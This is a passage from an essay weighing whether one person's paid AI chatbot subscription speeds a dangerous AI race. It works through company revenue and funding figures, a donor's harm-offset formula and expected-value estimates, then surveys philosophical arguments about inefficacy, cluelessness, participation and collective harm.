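| From about 0.21 to 0.47 | Do whatever the other does |
| Above about 0.47 | Race, whatever the other does |

Someone who thinks China would keep racing whatever America did is therefore assuming that its leaders care a great deal about coming first or don't take the risk of disaster seriously. In the middle range, they would race only because they expected America to, and an American slowdown they could verify might change their minds.

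An American customer's payment may still make a difference even if China would press on regardless. If China keeps the same speed whatever America does, it isn't replacing lost American progress. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and the danger begins with the first sufficiently powerful system. If they slowed down by a year, China would finish first and the danger would be delayed by only six months. But if they slowed down by a second, the danger would be delayed by the full second. China's progress is therefore a much better argument against a long American pause than for ignoring the effect of one subscription.

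## What one AI subscription can be expected to change

At the invented AI company, subscriptions paid for computing power by a fixed rule. At a real one, a subscription could speed up development indirectly. It adds to revenue, so investors value the company slightly more highly and lenders will lend it slightly more. The company can then raise more capital to spend on computing power and staff, which help it develop stronger models sooner.

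A person who subscribes on Anthropic's own website pays the company directly, unlike customers who buy through the online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which bring in nearly half of its revenue (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The subscriber's money is therefore certain to reach the company, and any slack comes between the company's receiving it and deciding how much to spend.

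### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and spend

Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for July to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and operating expenses of $17.5 billion. Customers therefore paid for nearly all of the company's operating costs. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that can convert into shares.

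OpenAI depended far more on investors in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for that year, which became public through the journalist Ed Zitron rather than an official filing. OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and spent $34 billion, so revenue covered about 38 cents of every dollar it spent.

Consumers supply a larger share of revenue at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was on track to earn over half its revenue from businesses by the end of the year, which would leave somewhat less than half for consumers. According to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 21% of Anthropic's revenue, including subscriptions bought by businesses.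 About 11,900 large customers supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the year to September, an average of $2.2 million each. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, an average of $229 each. The woman with the $20 subscription pays $240 a year, which is close to the small-customer average, and it would take about 9,000 subscriptions like hers to match the revenue from one average large customer.

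Much of the money from subscriptions goes into building the next model. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, about 60% of its revenue for the period. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the same period went on serving customers. So on average, less than $4 of every $20 customers paid went on the computing needed to answer them.

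### Customers who cost more than they pay

Individual cases differ widely from that average. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) finds that the lowest prices in the industry are below the cost of serving customers, and that private lenders cover the difference. A subscriber pays the same $20 whether she asks one question a week or works with the chatbot all day. For $20, a developer who pays by usage would get about a million tokens of output from Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (a token is three or four characters of text). A subscriber who gets more than that is paying less than the list price, and at some point serving her costs the company more than she pays.

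Heavy users don't necessarily slow the company down, even if it loses money on them, because they can help it raise capital. As an invented example, suppose a user pays $20 and costs $50 to serve, so the company loses $30. If investors value each additional regular user at $500, and the company raises 7% of its value as new capital, that user also brings in $35, which more than covers the loss.

People who use ChatGPT for free can also benefit OpenAI. They add to its user count, which had passed a billion a week by August 2026, and they can bring in revenue through advertisements, which Sacra notes OpenAI has tested in the free version. One person who cancelled a ChatGPT subscription in 2024 urged others to avoid the free version too, arguing that their data might be worth more to OpenAI than their money, though nobody outside the company can easily check this.

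A heavy user might instead slow research by taking up scarce computing time. But Anthropic has responded to shortages by renting more. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it bought $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice in the third quarter, at a much higher price than it pays under long contracts. Someone who overuses a subscription to sabotage the company may mostly add to that bill and make its product look more popular.

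### A price for the harm

In 2025 a donor to AI safety charities, who also subscribed to Anthropic's chatbot Claude, tried to put a number on the whole chain. The donor asked how much a subscriber would have to give to such charities to cancel the harm of each dollar spent on a subscription, and used this formula:

donation per dollar = V × K × H / S

V is the valuation a dollar of revenue adds to the company, and K is the share of its valuation that the company raises as capital. S is the yearly spending of all frontier AI companies. H is what it would cost to cancel all the harm this spending does.

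The donor set V at about 7 because investors typically valued a startup in 2025 at seven times its revenue. They valued Anthropic at 36 times its revenue, but the donor attributed the difference to hopes for future products. The donor set K at 5 to 20% and estimated S at $66 billion for 2026. The estimate of S was based on recent funding of $13 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI and perhaps $10 billion for Elon Musk's company xAI. It assumed that these three companies did half the industry's spending and that the money would last 18 months. These figures give $84 billion, not $66 billion, so the published result may be about 27% too high.

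H is mostly guesswork, as the donor admitted. The donor assumed that AI safety groups spend $30 million to $100 million a year and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough to make up for everything the AI companies do. That puts H between $300 million and $10 billion.

With mid-range values, a dollar of revenue adds $7 to the company's valuation and 70 cents to the capital it raises. If it would cost $1.7 billion to cancel the harm from $66 billion of spending, then at the same rate it would cost just under 2 cents to cancel the harm from spending that 70 cents.

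The donor's own answer was a median of 6 cents and a mean of 87 cents. The two differ because the donor used ranges instead of single numbers for the uncertain inputs. Most combinations of values imply very little harm, but a few imply a great deal and raise the mean. For example, nine results of 6 cents and one of $8.16 also have a median of 6 cents and a mean of 87 cents.

Someone who judges acts by their expected difference should use the mean, for the same reason that the man with the revolver can't excuse himself by saying that the chamber is usually empty. But the mean here depends on extreme guesses. Even with K at 20% and H at $10 billion, the formula gives only 21 cents if V is 7, and V must be nearly 29 to reach 87 cents. We can find the revolver's one-in-six chance by counting chambers, but nobody has comparable evidence for how likely these extremes are.

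### The same model with late-2026 figures

Most of the inputs have changed since 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the share price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 19 times the $80 billion that Sacra estimates for its annualized revenue at the end of October. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Together with Sacra's figures for earlier rounds, this gives a direct estimate of K:

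| Date | Capital raised | Valuation | Capital as a share of valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |
| November 2026 | $81.3 billion | $1.5 trillion | 5.4% |

So K is about 7% per round, near the bottom of the donor's range, though Anthropic raised money three times in 2026.

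Industry spending is harder to update, because many of the companies do not report it separately. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's operating expenses come to $70 billion a year. Adding OpenAI's $34 billion for 2025 gives $104 billion, which is certainly too low for the whole industry because it leaves out every other company and OpenAI's growth in 2026.

The formula uses only multiplication and division, so changing the central values but not the spread changes the median and the mean by the same factor. With V at 19, K at 7% and S at $104 billion, both rise by about 20%, to a median of 7 cents and a mean of $1.05. With the same K and S but V still at 7, they fall to about 3 cents and 39 cents. Going by the mean, the subscriber paying $20 a month would owe $21 a month in donations in the first case and $8 in the second.

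Choosing between 7 and 19 matters more than any other update, and we can't settle it from the accounts. Anthropic is valued at $19 per dollar of revenue, but that doesn't show that another dollar of revenue would add $19. On the first day of trading, the shares fell from 34% above the offer price at the open to 14% above it by mid-afternoon. The market's estimate thus moved by some $300 billion within hours, without any news of customers joining or leaving. Revenue does have some influence. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that prediction markets lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value by about 4% after third-quarter figures showed slower growth.

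The formula may also be misleading because it holds H fixed, so if the industry doubles its spending, each dollar appears to do half as much harm. If doubling the spending also doubles the danger, the harm per dollar stays the same, and a subscriber can't use the industry's growth as an excuse.

The donor also counted only the capital that a dollar of revenue attracts, not the dollar itself. That made some sense when AI companies ran mainly on investors' money. Now that customers pay nearly all of Anthropic's operating costs, the dollar itself should count too. At 19 times revenue and 7%, a dollar attracts $1.33 of capital. If 80 cents of the dollar is left after serving the customer, total spending rises by $2.13 instead of $1.33, which raises the estimates by 60%.

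### Whether these companies are short of money

Many people doubt that a subscription causes any of this extra capital to be spent. A participant in one forum discussion argued that if OpenAI needed another billion dollars, it would sell a billion dollars' worth of shares. A $20 subscription might raise the price of those shares slightly. OpenAI would then sell slightly fewer, and existing shareholders would keep a slightly larger part of the company, but OpenAI's spending wouldn't change. On this view, investors fully replace whatever a departing customer stops paying.

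Anthropic's position in late 2026 fits this description well. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion left before it sold shares to the public. Fortune (2026) described "relentless demand" from investors for the $65 billion round in May. The company seems to be shorter of computing power than of money, and another $20 from a subscriber doesn't increase the supply of chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, writes that the company's success depends on access to computing power. It would hardly have paid extra for short-term capacity if it could have had enough at the normal price.

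But the argument assumes that a company first works out how much it needs and then sells enough shares to raise that amount. Between September 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold and the amount it raised per round rose about sixfold. That is roughly what one would expect if companies raised more whenever investors were willing to give more. But Anthropic's needs were also growing quickly, so it's unclear from these figures whether its needs or investors' willingness determined how much it raised.

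Anthropic has also committed to spend far more than it has available. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, of which $70 billion is due within a year. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, more than twice the amount due within the year. But Sacra notes that about $447.5 billion of the commitments fall due before 2031. Even with the $81.3 billion from the share sale, roughly $220 billion of that will have to come from customers, lenders or new investors.

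New investors will want to know whether people pay for the product. Another forum participant pointed out that if everyone used the free version of ChatGPT, investors would become much less excited about AI companies. This person therefore preferred to think of a subscription as slightly increasing OpenAI's ability to make money from its products, by one divided by the number of subscribers, rather than as giving the company $20.

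The savings are a kind of buffer, but money carries over from one year to the next, so a payment that changes nothing in 2026 could still help pay for a data centre in 2029. A customer who expects the decisive period of the race to be over by then has less reason to worry about this delayed effect.

The same $20 may matter more to a company with larger losses. OpenAI spent 2.6 times its revenue in 2025, and Fortune mentions reports that OpenAI's shares were less in demand than Anthropic's. Falling revenue is a greater risk for a company that has to keep persuading investors to fund it than for one that could cover its losses from reserves for a year or two.

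### The payment in seconds

The donor's formula gives an answer in donations, which depends on the very uncertain cost of cancelling the harm. It is simpler to ask how much of the companies' work a subscription pays for. A year has 31.5 million seconds, and Anthropic spends at a rate of $70 billion a year, so

$240 / $70 billion × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 0.11 seconds

A year's subscription pays for about a tenth of a second of Anthropic's work, or about 0.07 seconds of the combined work of Anthropic and OpenAI, which together spend $104 billion a year. The figure would be smaller still if it included the rest of the industry.

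Only part of the $240 and of the $104 billion goes into research, but if that part is 60% of each, the share cancels and the estimate stays the same. The estimate would double if investors added a dollar of their own for each dollar of revenue, and it could fall almost to zero if money from elsewhere replaced a cancelled subscription.

The result, about 0.07 seconds, is roughly a twelfth of the 0.86 seconds that a subscription contributed at the invented company. That time is worth about $840 if a day's delay is worth $1 billion to the world, and about 84 cents if a day's delay is worth $1 million.

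A $240 subscription that pays for 0.07 seconds of work may bring a dangerous system forward by less than that. Suppose such a system becomes possible once the companies have spent a certain total on developing it. An extra $240 then brings that date forward by the time they would take to spend $240 at that point, and they are spending faster every year. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic's computing costs had reached nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023, and that OpenAI's are tripling each year. If total spending quadruples annually and the system is two years away, the extra $240 brings it forward by a sixteenth of 0.07 seconds, or less than five thousandths of a second.

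Money spent early could count for more than money spent late if it pays for tools that speed up later research. Rijo quotes a warning in Anthropic's November 2 filing that the company might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. On November 10 the company announced that it had reached the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If AI systems do more of the research, progress depends less on scarce human researchers, and money spent on computing power more reliably speeds up development.

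### Sooner or more likely

A customer can't tell from an estimate in seconds whether her payment makes a catastrophe more likely or only brings it forward. If a system is certain to kill everyone, having it a second sooner takes away about 250 years of life in total. If a subscription brings a system forward by the full 0.07 seconds, and that system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the expected loss from the earlier date is about 1.8 years of life.

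Suppose also that each extra year of preparation would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Losing 0.07 seconds of preparation then raises the chance by about 2 in 100 billion. Across eight billion people, that is an expected loss of 0.18 of a life, or about 7 years if each victim would have lived another 40. This is four times the expected harm from the earlier date. The gap would be much wider for someone who also counts future generations, because extinction would prevent them from existing, while a slightly earlier date would make little difference to them.

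The same payment also brings benefits forward. Suppose that the system, if safe, would prevent 30 million deaths a year, about half of all deaths in the world, and give each person it saved another 40 years. If there is a 90% chance that it is safe, having it 0.07 seconds sooner is worth about 2.5 years of life. That is more than the 1.8 years lost because a catastrophe would come earlier, but less than the further 7 years lost because a catastrophe becomes more likely.

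On these figures, the payment does more harm than good, but only because a year of preparation is so valuable. If an extra year lowered the chance of catastrophe by less than about 0.09 percentage points, the benefits would outweigh the harm. They would certainly do so if delay made a catastrophe more likely, for example by giving a more reckless developer time to catch up. Informed people disagree about all of these numbers by far more than it would take to change the conclusion.

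It also matters which company receives the money. A customer might pay Anthropic because she thinks the outcome will be safer with a careful developer in the lead. Anthropic's filing gives her some reason for doubt. Mowshowitz reads it as a plan to use AI to improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. He concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A company could follow that plan and still be safer than its competitors, but her money would help it move fast, and she would have to judge whether its greater care makes up for the speed.

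### Not knowing which way the effect goes

Philosophers discuss this kind of ignorance under the name of cluelessness. Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, reconstructs an influential argument by the philosopher James Lenman against consequentialism, the view that only results make acts right or wrong:

1. Nobody has any idea what the long-term effects of an act will be.
2. According to consequentialism, those effects determine what one ought to do.
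3. An adequate moral theory has to be action-guiding, so it can't rest on reasons that people are unable to know.
4. So consequentialism is not an adequate moral theory.

Lenman imagines a doctor who saves a pregnant woman's life, not knowing that Hitler will be among her descendants. Everyday acts have similar effects. A drive to the shops delays other people by a few seconds, which eventually changes when some couple conceives and therefore which child they have. That child's choices affect further births, and some of the people born because of the drive may do terrible things.

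The philosopher Hilary Greaves thinks such effects are not much of a problem when we have no reason to expect them to be bad rather than good. The drive is as likely to prevent a dictator's birth as to cause it, so the possibilities cancel. Greaves calls this "simple cluelessness". In cases of "complex cluelessness", there are systematic reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, preventing children from dying of malaria might increase the population, and people disagree about whether that would be good in the long run.

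An AI subscription involves both simple and complex cluelessness. Cancelling it might delay the customer's lunch and thereby change who is born in the next century, but she can ignore that possibility. Whether a faster Anthropic makes the world safer is a case of complex cluelessness, because the arguments about careful leaders, reckless rivals and time to prepare support different answers and can't be assumed to cancel out.

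Chappell replies to Lenman that people should act on the effects they can foresee until someone shows that they should revise their estimate. Saving a child has an expected value of one life saved, and vague worries about population don't change that. But people disagree about the foreseeable effects of a subscription. If the customer set aside every effect she couldn't weigh with confidence, the only one left would be that she gets a useful tool, so she would keep paying.

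That would ignore the evidence she does have. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that her payment does $840 of harm and a 40% chance that it does $840 of good, the expected harm is 0.6 × $840 − 0.4 × $840, or $168. This is one-fifth of what she would expect if she were certain the payment did harm, but it may still be more than the subscription is worth to her.

She might reply that 60% is too precise and that any figure from 40% to 70% seems reasonable. The expected effect then ranges from $168 of good to $336 of harm. Some philosophers think degrees of belief can be ranges like this. Chappell worries that this view could imply we have no more reason to support a charity that fights malaria than one that spreads it, since the long-term effects of both are so unclear.

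Chappell also rejects the third premise. If the fate of the world depends on whether someone pulls a lever left or right, and there is no way to find out which is safe, that person has no moral basis for choosing either direction. But it would be strange to conclude that the fate of the world doesn't matter. Similarly, a customer who doesn't know whether her payment helps or harms can't conclude that it makes no difference. She has a reason to look for better evidence, which she wouldn't have if she knew the payment did nothing.

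How much she should investigate depends on what she is deciding. Chappell suggests that someone giving away a few hundred dollars, with little chance of resolving the uncertainty soon, may reasonably ignore it, while someone directing billions should investigate. Someone paying $240 for a subscription is much closer to the first case. An executive choosing an AI supplier for a company that will spend $2.2 million a year on it has far more reason to find out which developers are careful.

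## Reasons to abstain that do not depend on making a difference

Some philosophers think a customer could have a reason to cancel even if she concludes that the effect of her $20 is too small to matter. They reject the inefficacy argument's first premise, that an act is wrong because of an outcome only if one could expect the outcome to be better without it.

### Helping

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, notes that voters who think their ballots contribute to a win are likely to fall back on another justification, such as civic duty, when someone points out that one vote won't decide it. She thinks they were right the first time, and in 2017 offered a condition for when an act could help to bring about an outcome. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, divides it into four parts:

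1. The act could be part of what causes the outcome.
2. It is possible that the outcome will occur.
3. It is possible that the outcome will not occur.
4. It is possible that the outcome will fail to occur at least partly because too few people act in this way.

When a person's act meets all four conditions, she has a reason to do it if the outcome is good and a reason not to if the outcome is bad.

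Nefsky's main example comes from Parfit. Ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert, and ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water. They can pour their pints into a cart that will take the water to the men, to be shared equally. One pint gives each man about a drop, which seems too little for him to feel. But while the cart is filling, the men might still stay thirsty partly because too few people give, so adding a pint could help.

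Once the cart is full, the men will get as much water as it can carry, so another pint is superfluous. A pint is also superfluous in Nefsky's case Certain Water, where Bill Gates has set up a perfectly reliable machine that will fill the cart however little people give. A superfluous act can still be a cause. In another of Nefsky's cases, which Gunnemyr quotes, someone turns a power hose on a full cart, so that most of the water the men drink comes from the hose. The hose is part of what relieves their thirst, but it doesn't help, because the full cart had already guaranteed their relief.

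In the AI subscriber's case, the relevant outcome is how fast the race goes, since a race is already under way but its speed is still uncertain. Nefsky treats climate change the same way, because some serious harm is now certain but how much depends on what people do next. The heads of several AI companies have voiced support for slowing down, and small customers supply about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. So the race might slow, and it might fail to slow partly because too few customers cancel. If a slower race would be safer, Nefsky's condition gives the subscriber a reason to cancel.

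Her payment would be like the hose if the company had already secured all the money it could spend before a dangerous system arrived. Anthropic is rich but not in that position, since it still has to find much of the money for its computing commitments. Someone who expects the decisive period to end within a year or two could more reasonably say that the company already has all the money it can use in that time.

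Fanciullo objects in *What Is the Point of Helping?* that the condition depends on something irrelevant. Suppose a single mechanism replaces the other 9,999 people and will release either 9,999 pints or none. Adding a pint then seems pointless. Nefsky could agree, because the men can't go thirsty for lack of other people's acts if a mechanism has replaced those people. But she would then have to say the same about 9,999 separate mechanisms, each as likely to release its pint as a person would have been. Fanciullo finds it hard to believe that a reason to give could disappear just because the other pints come from mechanisms, particularly if everyone else on Earth is dying in the desert.

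This problem is less artificial than it looks, because AI subscriptions renew automatically. In any month, some customers decide to keep paying and others have forgotten that they are paying. It would be strange if the woman's reason to cancel depended on how many customers were in each group.

### One cause among many

Nefsky's first condition assumes that an act can be part of a cause without being decisive. The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended this idea for elections in *Why Citizens Should Vote* (1999). He compared votes to forces pushing an object in different directions. When the object moves, every push in that direction is part of the cause, even if the object would have moved without that push. Likewise, everyone who votes for the winner helps cause her victory, even in a landslide, and can take some of the credit or blame.

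Under a more precise test from the legal scholar Richard Wright, an act counts if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome and would not have been enough without that act. Gunnemyr illustrates the test with two people who independently start fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Neither person made a difference to whether the house burned, but each fire passes the test because it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough without the other fire. A vote for a candidate who wins by 60 votes to 40 also passes, because any 51 of the 60 were enough and 50 might not have been.

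By this test, the subscriber can be a part cause of the next model even if the company could have paid for it without her. But being a cause doesn't always seem to matter. Gunnemyr discusses an engineer who switches a late train from the left-hand track to the right. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives exactly as late as it would have on the left. Wright's test makes the engineer a cause of the late arrival, yet the delay gave her no reason to leave the switch alone. If investors would have supplied every dollar that the subscriber pays, she is in much the same position as the engineer, because she changes only where the money comes from.

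### Bringing an outcome closer

Gunnemyr objects that Nefsky's condition considers what might happen but ignores what other people are actually doing. Suppose two friends agree to have lunch but forget to say where. They always go to one of two restaurants, and the nearer one is better for both. Today, one of them has absent-mindedly gone to the further one. The other has no reason to go to the nearer one, because they wouldn't meet. But Nefsky's condition implies that going there could help, because they could have met there and might fail to do so partly because too few of them go there.

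Gunnemyr and the philosopher Caroline Touborg offer a replacement based on how secure an outcome is. An outcome that will happen is more secure the more things would have to change to prevent it, and one that won't happen is less secure the more things would have to change to bring it about. On their view, a person has a reason to do one thing rather than another if doing it makes a better outcome more secure and a worse one less secure.

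Suppose three neighbours are painting their boats beside a lake. The lake's ecosystem will collapse if two or more of them use a cheap toxic paint, and all three use it. None of them could have saved the lake alone, so each can say that the fish would have died anyway. But if one had used the safe paint, only one more neighbour, instead of two, would have had to switch to save the fish. In the desert, if 6,000 people have given their pints and 9,000 pints would fully relieve the men, another pint reduces the shortfall from 3,000 to 2,999. At lunch, the friend has no reason to go to the nearer restaurant, because going there would take the two of them further from meeting.

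The subscriber can reason the same way. If a company would slow down once a million customers had left, and 10,000 have left so far, her cancellation reduces the number still needed from 990,000 to 989,999.

Gunnemyr and Touborg also treat reasons as comparative, which helps when someone has more than two options. In one of their examples, a railway switch can send a train to the station quickly, send it slowly or derail it. There is a reason to send the train slowly rather than derail it, but no reason to send it slowly rather than quickly. Suppose a customer thinks it is most dangerous to pay a careless company, less dangerous to pay a careful one and safest to pay neither. She then has a reason to pay the careful company rather than the careless one, but no reason to pay the careful company rather than cancel.

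The weak point is that this reason depends on which possibilities we consider. If we treat it as settled that the two neighbours will use the toxic paint, nothing the third does brings the lake's survival any closer, and the reason disappears. Gunnemyr and Touborg reply that people deciding what to do should normally treat other people's choices as open. The subscriber may ask why she should do that when she is almost certain that the other 989,999 customers will go on paying.

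This account also doesn't settle how strong the reason is. Gunnemyr and Touborg aim to show only that there is some point in giving a pint, not that anyone must. A step from 990,000 customers to 989,999 is the same step whether the remaining customers are about to leave or never will, though it surely matters more if they are about to. One could give the reason more weight when the outcome is more serious, when the contribution is larger and when other people are likely to do the rest. Nefsky's account could use the same weights. But adding them means multiplying the size of an effect by something like its probability, and the result will often be small where the expected difference is small. If so, the subscriber has a reason to cancel, but the usefulness of her chatbot may easily outweigh it.

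Under these accounts too, she has a reason to subscribe instead if paying a careful developer makes the world safer.

### Taking part

In *Participation and Superfluity* (2020), the philosophers Wieland and van Oeveren argue that a person can have a reason to act even if her act is not useful. Using Kagan's distinction between the stuff that people add to and the outcome it produces, they say that a person participates in causing an outcome if she adds to the stuff, and the stuff causes the outcome because enough others add to it too. She then has a reason to act if the group does good and a reason not to if it does harm. Her intentions don't matter, whereas they do in the philosopher Christopher Kutz's account of complicity. An AI subscriber adds to revenue, so if revenue drives a dangerous race, she participates in causing it.

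Nefsky replies with a case in which three walkers meet two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One walker puts in $5 and another $10, which together buy three bars. The third has only a quarter, which would raise the total to $15.25, still enough for only three bars. Adding the quarter would make the third walker a participant in feeding the hikers, but Nefsky sees no moral reason to add it.

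Her other case concerns harm. Two villains are flooding a canal to drown a man who can't swim, and a passer-by jumps in to save him. The rescuer's body raises the water too little to affect him. By Wieland and van Oeveren's definition, she is participating in the drowning, and this counts at least slightly against the rescue. Similarly, a safety researcher who pays for access to a model to expose its flaws adds to the company's revenue. If her fee couldn't speed up the race at all, it is hard to see why paying it should count against her.

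Nefsky argues that even if participation matters, it doesn't explain why anyone should give a whole pint, since a single drop also adds water to the cart. Wieland and van Oeveren accept that participation has no degrees. A customer who replaced her $20 monthly plan with 20 cents' worth of requests a month would participate as fully as before, though the company would receive 99% less money from her.

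Wieland later made the reason stronger the more likely the group is to cause the harm. It is then strongest when the harm is certain, so the subscriber would have more reason to cancel once nobody could slow the race than while somebody still could. Nefsky thinks this is backwards for anyone trying to prevent harm. She allows that there may also be a reason not to take part in inevitable harm, as many people feel about George and the weapons laboratory. But she treats that as a separate problem, and thinks participation can give someone a reason to help prevent a harm only if their act could be of some use.

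### What if everyone did that?

The question "What if everyone did that?" relies on the premise that an act is wrong if everyone doing it would have terrible results, regardless of what a single act contributes. Kant's related test is whether a person could will that everybody act on her principle. Under either test, the subscriber can't excuse herself by saying that the other customers will pay whether or not she does.

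But many acts are harmless because few people do them. In Nefsky's example, people would be crushed if a whole city walked down the same quiet street at once, but that is no reason for anyone to avoid the street today. The act can be described more fully as walking down the street when it is nearly empty, which everyone could do safely. The subscriber can likewise describe her act as paying only when one payment changes nothing, and by definition no such payment does any harm by itself. The philosopher David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that once a description covers every relevant circumstance, including what other people are doing, the test gives the same answer as asking about the effects of the single act.

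So a great deal depends on how her act is described. The results might well be good if everyone "used AI" and would be terrible if everyone "funded an unsafe race", but the second description assumes both that the race is unsafe and that her payment funds it. "Paying $20 a month for a chatbot" assumes neither. If a billion people did that, they would spend $240 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic and OpenAI together spend at the rates given earlier. Whether this would be a disaster depends on how much of the money went toward making development faster and how much toward making it more careful.

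Gunnemyr shows that Nefsky's account has the same difficulty. If the relevant act is "pouring in one's pint", then a man who pours a pint of sand into the water cart could help the thirsty men. But a description can also be too specific. The owner of an antique steam car that runs on fossil fuel could say that driving such cars will never affect the climate, because there are so few of them. Gunnemyr suggests that a description should pick out the acts that contribute to the outcome. For the subscriber, it would include the fact that the company receives her money and how it spends it, but not her job or her reason for wanting a chatbot. This requires knowing which acts contribute, however, and proponents of the inefficacy argument dispute that a single payment contributes anything.

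Rule consequentialists can choose between rules by comparing their expected results, which is better than arguing about labels. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), the philosopher Brad Hooker holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone accepted them. A rule against paying any AI developer would deprive people of a lot of useful help. A rule against paying careless ones might do much better, because a careless company would lose nearly all its customers. If that is the best rule, the subscriber must follow it even though few others do.

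J. J. C. Smart, who co-wrote the book in which Williams described George, called this sort of reasoning "rule worship". If a rule is good only because of its results, it is hard to see why anyone should follow it when those results won't come about. Rule consequentialists can answer that people who judge every case separately make mistakes and excuse themselves too easily. That answer is convincing for promises, which most people already keep, but less so for a rule about AI companies that hardly anyone follows, especially since customers struggle to tell which developers are careful.

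### Fairness to people who abstain

Someone who sneaks onto the subway makes no noticeable difference to the trains, but it seems unfair to ride for free when other passengers pay. Nefsky discusses a general version of this idea by the philosopher Garrett Cullity. In his version, if people together have an obligation to prevent a harm and others do their part, it is unfair for someone to leave the work to them. A chatbot subscriber who wants a slower race might be doing this. If enough other people gave up their chatbots and the race slowed, she would enjoy the extra safety and still have hers.

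Nefsky objects that fairness can't by itself explain why anyone should abstain, because an appeal to fairness presupposes that abstaining could be of some use. Suppose the subscriber's friends gave up coffee to slow AI development. She wouldn't treat them unfairly by ordering a cup, because giving up coffee does nothing to slow it. If cancelling a subscription is equally useless, keeping one isn't unfair either. So fairness can only strengthen a reason to cancel that she already has.

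The fairness argument also requires that others are doing their part. Only a few people have cancelled so far, and many customers would deny that they have any shared obligation to slow the race. Fairness should provide a stronger reason to abstain as more people do so, even if each additional cancellation has no more effect than the last.

### Restraint and organising

Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, asks which duties people could not reasonably reject, given the alternatives and assuming that most people, but not all, will comply. Banning every type of act that sometimes adds up to serious harm would be too strict. It would stop a walker from exploring a wilderness that thousands of visitors would ruin, even if nobody else was going there. Kahn prefers a duty, based on Nefsky's condition, to hold back when there is a significant risk of serious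 harm, the harm is still avoidable, and acts like one's own could help to cause it.

A duty based on Parfit's work would demand less, because it would apply only to the smallest group whose restraint could prevent the harm. Kahn compares the two duties using the example of a lake into which 20 people release one chemical, 30 people release another, and 40 people release a third. Each chemical is harmless alone, but any mixture of all three gives off a deadly gas. The Parfitian duty would require only the 20 people releasing the first chemical to stop, while the other duty would require all 90 to stop.

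Building a dangerous AI system likewise takes chips, researchers and money. A few chipmakers could probably stop the race by themselves, so the Parfitian duty would fall on them and leave customers free to subscribe. Kahn objects that such a duty fails if even one member of the small group ignores it, and this is a serious worry about chipmakers too. She also thinks it unfair to burden 20 people who have done nothing worse than the other 70. That objection is weaker here because a chipmaker contributes far more to the race than a customer does.

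Kahn would allow exceptions for people with a strong reason to act, so that the duty of restraint is not too demanding, much as a city might ban diesel cars from its centre but exempt disabled drivers. A blind customer who relies on a chatbot to describe images would have a better claim to an exception than someone who pays for one for amusement. Kahn also considers a looser duty to hold back most of the time. Neither version settles whether the woman with the $20 subscription, who finds the chatbot useful at work but could manage without it, may keep it for part of the year.

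Kahn acknowledges the larger problem that people who hold back make real sacrifices with no assurance that enough others will join them. She therefore thinks their main duty is to work with others to establish government rules, which can spread the sacrifices more fairly and bind people who would not hold back voluntarily. They also have a duty to hold back themselves, but only if serious harm is likely before the rules are in place. On this view, a subscriber who expects dangerous systems within a few years may have to cancel her subscription as well as campaign for rules, while one who expects them much later could keep subscribing as she campaigns.

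But the inefficacy argument applies to campaigning too. Gunnemyr observes that Sweden's climate policies would most likely be the same whether or not he worked to change them. A customer who keeps her subscription because one payment changes nothing can't simply say she will support regulation instead. She would need some reason to think her evenings of campaigning are more likely to affect the race than her $20 a month.

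## Whether racing to build stronger AI is wrong

A person can be complicit only if someone else, the principal wrongdoer, has committed a wrong. When people help to cause a bad outcome but nobody has done anything wrong, as in a traffic jam, nobody is complicit. For the woman with the $20 subscription, the principal wrongdoer would have to be the AI company.

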